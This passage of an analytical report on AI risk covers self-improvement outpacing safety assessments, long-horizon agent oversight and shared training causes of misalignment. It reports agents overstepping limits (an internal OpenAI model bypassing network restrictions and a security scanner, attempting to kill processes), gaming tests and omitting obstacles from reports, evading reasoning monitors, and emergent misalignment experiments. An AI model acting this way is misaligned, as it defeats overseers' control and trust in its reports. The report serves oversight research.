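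The institutions disagree mostly about influence on the public and less about deception of overseers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts such deception under the research category "Undermining Safeguards", and an agent's manipulation of outsiders during a long task under "Long-range Autonomy". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts harmful manipulation under misuse and has a separate level for stealth, which it groups with misalignment. Sycophancy fits none of these categories well. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users like the model.

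Two competing companies both assign deceiving overseers and manipulating the public to different kinds of work, which supports the view that these risks are separate problems. This division doesn't prove that their causes are separate, because a company may divide its work according to its teams' skills.

### Whether one remedy could cover every route

Honesty is the most promising candidate. An honest model would not invent people to vouch for its code, and it would warn the man with the doubtful business that he might lose his savings. But a propagandist with his own copy of a model can train the honesty out of it. He may not need to, since accurate claims persuade about as well as false ones, and he can ask an honest model to list only the true facts that favour his side.

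Developers could instead make their models refuse political persuasion. That would stop some propagandists, but it would also give developers influence over public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side of a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Refusing to write campaign material also wouldn't stop models from flattering users in private conversations.

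Making AI's messages shorter and slower would remove its advantage over expert persuaders, and a company could easily limit how much its agents write to their reviewers. The same limit on messages to the public would block useful information along with propaganda. It would have done little to help the software maintainer, whose problem was that the messages came from invented people. Identity checks would have been more useful to him, but they would not have helped ChatGPT's users, who already knew they were talking to a machine.

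Checks that don't depend on anyone's impression would help against both flattery and deceptive agents. A company can score answers against known facts instead of users' approval, and a reviewer can run code in isolation before reading any description of it. Such checks work only partly against manipulation of public opinion. Fact-checkers can test whether a claim about immigration figures is true, but no test can establish how many immigrants a country should admit.

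Monitoring after release comes closest to covering every kind of manipulation described here, because people noticed each kind once it had begun. However, the monitors look for different signs and respond in different ways. Anthropic's investigators look for suspicious accounts and ban them, OpenAI's staff noticed a change in tone and restored an old model, and AISI's security team saw unusual network traffic and stopped the test. An investigator who is good at finding fake news sites might not recognize flattering answers as a problem.

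## Self-improvement and checks that go out of date

People who monitor AI systems learn what to look for from the models they already know. When a new model arrives, some of that knowledge goes out of date. Self-improvement could make new models arrive faster, and it means that existing models help shape their successors.

### The cycle

AI agents at the large developers write training code, run experiments and monitor training runs. Their work helps produce a better model, which can then do more of the research on the next model. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

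The cycle is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what counts. Some use the term whenever a model's abilities help to improve models. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for development that no longer needs people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is. Two of them summarised the paper in a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

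The most important question is whether the feedback is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose a company needs eight months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 25% faster. If each generation takes 10% more work than the last, the next one takes 8 × 1.1 / 1.25, or about 7 months, and later ones take even less time. If each generation takes 40% more work, the next one takes about 9 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more than before.

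### Assessments that end too late

Much of the overseers' process model, their picture of the system, comes from safety assessments, which take time. If capability doubles every d months and an assessment takes L months, then capability grows during the assessment by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every four months, then by the end of a two-month assessment the newest system is about 1.4 times as capable as the one tested. If capability doubles every month, the newest system is four times as capable.

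| Length of assessment | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The gap depends only on the ratio of L to d. If a company's models start to improve twice as fast, the company has to finish its assessments in half the time to keep the gap the same.

Outside reviews can take so long that newer models exist by the time they are published. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By then Anthropic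 had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic may have assessed those models itself, but the public had an outside opinion only on the older ones.

The formula treats growth as smooth, but companies replace one model with another. An assessment remains true of the model it covered, so the danger arises when a company is already using the next one. A company that keeps each new model out of use until its assessment is complete has no gap, but it delays each model by L months.

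The formula also assumes that d stays constant, which is doubtful when AI speeds up its own development. Suppose capability doubles every four months during the first half of a two-month assessment and every two months during the second half. The factor is then 2^(1/4 + 1/2), or about 1.7 instead of 1.4. But AI could also make the assessors faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's staff use AI, points out that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too. If L and d shrink at the same rate, the gap does not grow. However, assessors who rely on AI then need some way to know that it is not missing the same problems they are.

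A model's danger does not always rise with its capability. A model can become twice as good at mathematics without becoming any harder to supervise, and a small change can make a test useless. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. An overseer who knew only that the new model was somewhat more capable would not have known to distrust those monitors.

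### Faults that pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its own faults. It may write some of the training data, grade the answers that the new model learns from, or report on how the training is going. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work. If a model with this habit graded the next model's reports, it might give high marks to those with the same omissions. If it monitored the training run, staff might never learn that something had gone wrong.

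Models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which did not mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and another team found it in a small model from Google.

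Cloud and colleagues also reported that misalignment could spread in this way, which is more worrying because a person reading the training data would see nothing wrong with it. But they did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, the networks that developers start from before further training. A company that trains each generation from scratch may avoid the problem. The 2026 paper narrows the danger further by attributing the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its experiments used openly available models because OpenAI does not reveal how it carries out such training for customers. The effect is real but may depend on technical choices, and one step from teacher to student is little evidence of whether a fault would survive several generations.

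A model that edits its own weights is a more direct case of inheritance, because everything it doesn't change carries over. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a freely available model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to maths problems, and a workspace for testing changes. In eight sessions under one set of rules, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

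Each session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another and the experiment did not complete the self-improvement cycle. Nobody has replicated it yet. Its designers still want a person to approve every model produced through self-improvement. That person would need more than the maths score, because the score could rise while the model became less honest.

Inheritance matters because faults can accumulate. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices. If each fault disappears when the next model replaces the old one, the chance that the current model has such a fault stays at 5%. If models inherit every fault, the chance after five generations is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Models might inherit good traits too, and testers might eventually notice an old fault, so the actual figure depends on how well each generation's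 tests work.

### How much research AI does

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

In November, the company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) explains.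 The agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with important insights.

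By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index has the same weakness as having a model grade its successor. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That projection extrapolates from a short trend, and the hardest tasks may well be the last that Claude becomes able to lead.

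AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the pace inside a developer. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

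This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions these redactions alongside the company's plan to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details could help other developers go faster.

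In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company may not progress 12 times as fast. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). This is an example of Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa of METR likewise argues that research does not speed up in proportion to the amount of code written, although some of his colleagues disagree.

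The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is a problem for control, because a company that wants to go faster has the most to gain by cutting back that review.

OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% higher. These figures cover different models and periods, but they are a reason not to assume that every developer has doubled its speed.

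Nobody has shown that the feedback can sustain itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information. In their July note, Cunningham and his co-author listed shortages of data, computing power and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might end early. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Wen's survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce further ones. The studies it covered did not establish that such improvement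 reliably accelerates.

### A cause of failure or an amplifier

Since the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has tracked self-improvement as a danger separate from long-range autonomy. It separated the two because a rapid acceleration in self-improvement could be hard to monitor and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. New capabilities and risks might emerge faster than the company's oversight could identify them. On this account, overseers could lose control even if no criminal used the models and no model was misaligned at the start, because they would be making decisions about a system that no longer resembled the one they had tested.

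But speed alone does not cause harm. If a company's models doubled in capability every month but were all honest, accurate and out of criminals' reach, the company's assessments would be badly out of date, yet no harm would follow. Harm also requires a misuser, a bad goal or a mistake. Self-improvement makes each of these more dangerous, because the model can do more and people have less time to notice the problem. It therefore amplifies other causes of harm, as competition does in Grey and Segerie's account.

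One can test the two positions with a case in which progress is fast but AI does none of the research. If a company hired so many engineers that its models doubled in capability every month, its assessments would go out of date as quickly as they would under self-improvement at the same pace. Checks therefore go out of date because of the pace of progress, whether people or AI systems produce it.

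A company could leave all its research to AI but wait three years between models and assess each one thoroughly. Its assessments would be up to date, but a model could still pass a fault to its successor, and the staff might understand each new model less because they did less of the work on it. Self-improvement would cause these problems at any speed. It therefore amplifies other problems when it shortens the time for checks, but is itself a cause when it introduces or preserves faults that human researchers would have avoided. The evidence for faster progress is currently better than the evidence that serious faults pass between generations of models.

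A self-improvement cycle that amplifies misuse and manipulation can also be a common cause of both. Without it, hackers would wait longer for stronger models, and reviewers would have more time to learn how a model misleads them, but most of the misuse and manipulation would remain.

### Thresholds and pace

If self-improvement is a cause, developers need a threshold for the capability itself. OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. A sign of this would be an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

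GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at the High level that OpenAI has released to the public. Before expanding internal use, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model. This is close to the definition of High, but the poll did not measure how much faster the research goes.

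The Critical threshold shows how hard it is to use pace as a warning. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring as much progress as 15 months did then, so a company that waited several months before declaring the threshold crossed would do so only after more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 pace. An assessment that took 30 days in 2024 would have to finish in six at the faster pace to fall no further behind development. Testing for an agent that outperforms human scientists might give an earlier warning, but only if the tests can recognise one.

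Companies may also disagree with outsiders about whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own work, but after reading METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little information about the overall risk.

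If self-improvement is mainly an amplifier, the thresholds that matter most are those for the dangers it amplifies, such as the ability to break into computers or deceive overseers. Developers would test for these each time capability grew by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates. For example, a company might accept capability growing by a factor of 1.4 during an assessment, which would limit the assessment to half the doubling time. If capability began to double every month instead of every four, the company would have to cut its assessments from two months to two weeks, slow down its models, or do some of both.

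This is a practical reason to slow development, as some have called for, and it doesn't depend on proving that an intelligence explosion is near. A slower pace gives assessors time to finish. But it does not remove a fault that a model has passed to its successor, so assessors would have to use some of the extra time to look for such faults with tests and data that the older model did not produce.

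## Long-horizon autonomy and the gap between checks

A person who gives an AI agent a long task approves the intended result but not the steps. Suppose a library asks an agent to merge two catalogues over a weekend and remove the duplicate records. If the agent mistakes different editions of a novel for duplicates, it may repeat the error thousands of times. It may also adopt side goals that help with the task but that nobody approved, such as getting into the loans database to see which copies readers prefer. If the librarian checks on Sunday evening and orders the agent to stop, it will already have made most of the deletions.

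An agent that asked before every step would avoid these problems, but it would save its user little time. The gap between checks also grows when each person supervises more agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A researcher who spends ten minutes on each of 16 agents gets back to the first one after two hours and 40 minutes.

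### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has a probability p of being an unsafe act, whatever happened in the other steps. The chance of at least one unsafe act in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, the risk grows as follows.

| Steps | Chance of at least one unsafe act | Average number of unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
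| 50,000 | 99% | 5 |

A company that tested this agent only on tasks of 100 steps would see one bad run in a hundred. It might reasonably accept that risk, then be surprised by how many more runs went bad on tasks a hundred times as long.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because failures tend to cluster in certain tasks. The evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

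If unsafe acts cluster in the same way, the formula overstates how many runs go wrong and understates how badly they go. Suppose 99 runs in 100 are completely safe, but in the other one something makes the agent more likely to act unsafely, with a 1% chance at each step. The average is still 0.01% per step. But over 10,000 steps, only about 1% of runs contain an unsafe act, instead of 63%, and each of those runs contains about 100 of them. In AISI's test of cyber agents, most of the unsanctioned actions similarly came from one agent's sustained effort.

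Short tests instead underestimate the risk if the agent becomes less reliable as it goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If the risk of an unsafe act is 0.01% per step for the first 1,000 steps and 0.05% after that, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is about 99%. A company that measured the risk in short tests would expect 63%.

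Agents can also correct their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes models' progress on long tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But the ability to correct mistakes helps more with accuracy than with safety. An agent can fix a faulty line of code an hour after writing it, but if it publishes a confidential file, it can't undo the disclosure.

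Clustering is a reason not to take the 63% literally. The decline over long runs is more worrying for a developer, because short tests can't reveal it.

### When an order to stop comes too late

An overseer can prevent harm only if

detection time + response time < time to harm

with all three measured from the start of the unsafe activity or, for the response, from the moment of detection. Suppose the library's backup system overwrites the old catalogue an hour after the agent starts deleting the wrong records, which makes the loss permanent. The librarian needs 15 minutes to log in and stop the agent, so she has to notice the problem within 45 minutes. If she checks every 45 minutes or more often, and recognises the problem when she sees it, she will be in time. If she checks every three hours, and the trouble is equally likely to start at any moment between checks, she will be in time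 in only a quarter of cases (45/180).

Checking more often doesn't help if responding takes longer than the harm takes to happen. If the backup system overwrites the catalogue after ten minutes and the librarian needs longer than that to respond, she will be too late even if she watches the screen all weekend. She could shorten the response with an automatic stop, or delay the harm by keeping the backup for a week. She could also make the agent queue its deletions for her approval, so that none happen until she has looked at them.

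Barrett and colleagues consider AI systems that act too fast for people to react. Overseers then have to act on predictions of what the system will do, and those predictions may be poor because the system is fast and complex. The librarian, for example, would have to guess on Friday which records the agent might misjudge on Saturday. If she didn't think of different editions, she would have no reason to forbid deleting them.

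### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete without help. It times skilled professionals on software tasks and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

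The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast, for example, would finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in three hours, and someone who checks twice a day may miss the entire run.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data as of 6 October 2026.

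| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. The choice of horizon therefore determines whether an overseer would double the gap between checks or hardly change it. The 80% horizon is the better guide, although an agent that fails one time in five still needs supervision. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus goes further and argues that a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all.

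METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one accurately, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones. METR's method fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a task of about 20 seconds. That figure is rough, and the curve may have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

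The longest measurements are the least certain. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. The set has few tasks hard enough to show where the strongest models fail. In January, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five and estimated the human time for the rest. Even for Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from about five hours to 61. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

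The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 12 hours could really be about 5 hours or about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's January estimate was 89 days for models since 2024.

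METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

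This weakness matters for unsupervised work. A computer can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether the library's agent may open the loans database takes judgement. An agent might therefore become capable of week-long tasks before anyone can trust it to make such decisions alone.

Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use agents. Between June and October, the length of task that agents could handle inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that agents will soon do years of work unaided. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent can do damage during a task it never completes.

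### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described its staff's use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. OpenAI limited and monitored the model's use, but it still behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it off the public internet, then uploaded its work. Earlier models had given up when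 they met such restrictions.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's submission. Publication takes effect almost at once, so the better time to intervene was the hour before it, when a monitor that recognised what the model was trying to do could have paused the model. The leaked training method did little harm, but leaking customers' medical records in the same way would have been serious.

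In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to a problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them even though they were private. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model changed its approach to avoid triggering it. The model wrote in its comments to the user that it was bypassing the scanner.

The scanner examined actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself. A bank that reviews only transfers above £1,000 has the same problem. It will miss 50 transfers of £900 to the same account, which total £45,000. To catch them, the bank has to add up the transfers and ask where the money is going, rather than review each one twice. Similarly, someone reading the model's whole record could have asked what it was trying to obtain.

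OpenAI paused the model's use and made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and this kept the model within them for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

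OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect. If only the timeout prevented damage, OpenAI's rating fits the outcome better than it fits the risk.

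OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, although agents in a separate test it ran broke into Hugging Face that month. The replay is encouraging but limited evidence, since OpenAI published no success rates and could not recreate the original conditions exactly. It had also built the safeguards with these failures in mind, so they may work less well against new ones.

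### Three explanations for an unsafe run

An agent may act unsafely because it has misunderstood the task, is pursuing a score instead of the task, or has a goal of its own. The library's agent could leave a bad catalogue for any of these reasons.

| Explanation | What the library's agent does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstands the task. | It deletes different editions because it thinks they are duplicates. | Give clearer instructions, or a task within its ability. |
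| It pursues the score. | A program counts records with identical titles, so the agent alters the titles until the count is zero. | Change how the library measures success, and stop rewarding the trick in training. |
| It has a goal of its own. | It wants to keep running, so it leaves some duplicates in place to prolong the job. | Retrain or replace the model, and restrict its permissions in the meantime. |

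Barrett and colleagues likewise distinguish overestimating a system's ability from two ways its goal can be wrong. In the first, developers reward a measure that differs slightly from what they want, and tests don't reveal the difference. In the second, the system acquires a different goal during training and appears to behave well until it is deployed.

There is good evidence that agents pursue scores. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model obtained hidden material containing the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

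OpenAI's incidents are harder to classify. The attempt to retrieve other systems' solutions looks like pursuit of a score. The upload to GitHub began with two conflicting instructions, which suggests a misunderstanding. But that does not explain why the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions, which should have made it reconsider. During the replay, the model also tried without good reason to enter computers assigned to other employees. None of this requires a hidden goal, and the model's openness about avoiding the scanner is evidence against one. That evidence is not conclusive, because a system could be open about one thing and hide another.

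The librarian could test the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the deletions stop when she explains that different editions are not duplicates, the agent had probably misunderstood. If it stops altering titles when she replaces the counting program with her own inspection of a random sample, it was probably pursuing the score. If neither change helps, it becomes more likely that the agent has a goal of its own, but she would first have to rule out that the job is too hard for it. The agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

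She can benefit from checking more often without knowing the explanation. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.01% per step, checking every 100 steps instead of every 10,000 cuts the average wait between an unsafe act and the next check from 5,000 steps to 50, whatever caused the act. But more frequent checks don't make the first unsafe act less likely, so they help only with harm that takes time or builds up.

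The best kind of check still depends on the cause. An agent that has misunderstood has no reason to hide anything, so a glance at its recent deletions may be enough. An agent that pursues a score will try to make its work look good on whatever is scored, so the librarian should look at something that does not affect the score. An agent with its own goal may behave well until a scheduled check has passed, so she should check at unpredictable times.

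A fix for one kind of failure is less likely to work for another than a check is. Clearer instructions don't help if the agent understood the original ones and ignored them. Improving how an agent is scored doesn't remove a goal it already has. A developer that penalises only the cheating it catches may even make the problem worse, by training the model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

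More frequent checks therefore help with three failures that have different causes, which gives the one-problem view some support. They don't help when the person checking is a fraudster, who will use them to make sure the AI is carrying out the fraud as planned.

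## Whether different failures share a source in training

A model that flatters its users, one that deceives its reviewers and an agent that cheats for a better score may all have learned these habits in training. If a single flaw in training produced several of them, fixing it could lower several risks. A developer could do this alone, whereas removing competition, another common cause, would require its rivals' agreement.

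### How to test for a common cause

The best test changes one thing in a model's training, holds its capability fixed, and measures failures that the training did not directly target. For example, researchers might train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with honest answers and the other with dishonest ones. If the second copy also starts to seek power and sabotage its tests, but is still as good at mathematics as the first, then the dishonest answers caused both new failures.

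Comparing existing models is easier, but it provides weaker evidence because capability raises many risks at once. A more capable model writes better fraudulent emails, argues more persuasively and works for longer without help, so these risks can rise together across models even if no common flaw causes them.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, acceptance of correction and other behaviour under pressure. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, so a single statistical factor could describe much of the difference between them. The main exception was self-preservation: models that scored higher on it tended to do worse overall.

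Other tests have found different numbers of factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to the factor that included truthfulness. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single dominant factor, but it looked only at how models refuse different kinds of harmful request. Refusal and honesty may therefore be separate traits.

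Capability accounts for some of these patterns. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with capability. The link may be weaker for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment scores weakened from −0.45 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. Models of similar capability also differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that training matters. But a careful developer may do many things well, so comparing developers can't show whether any single practice improves several scores.

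### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues came much closer to the ideal test. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that had security flaws. The users had not asked for these flaws and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in other areas.

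Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned in the standard tests. The misalignment therefore came from training the model to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it, not from fine-tuning in general or insecure code by itself.

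The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated correct and incorrect answers to thousands of questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

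The effect also appeared when a model had no bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. This model also became misaligned outside the field it was trained in.

### From cheating to deception

These experiments used deliberately bad data, but models can also learn in ordinary training to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting faults in the tests. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat this way could make a model misaligned more broadly. They used the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. After further training as a chat assistant, the model was still misaligned in some contexts but not others.

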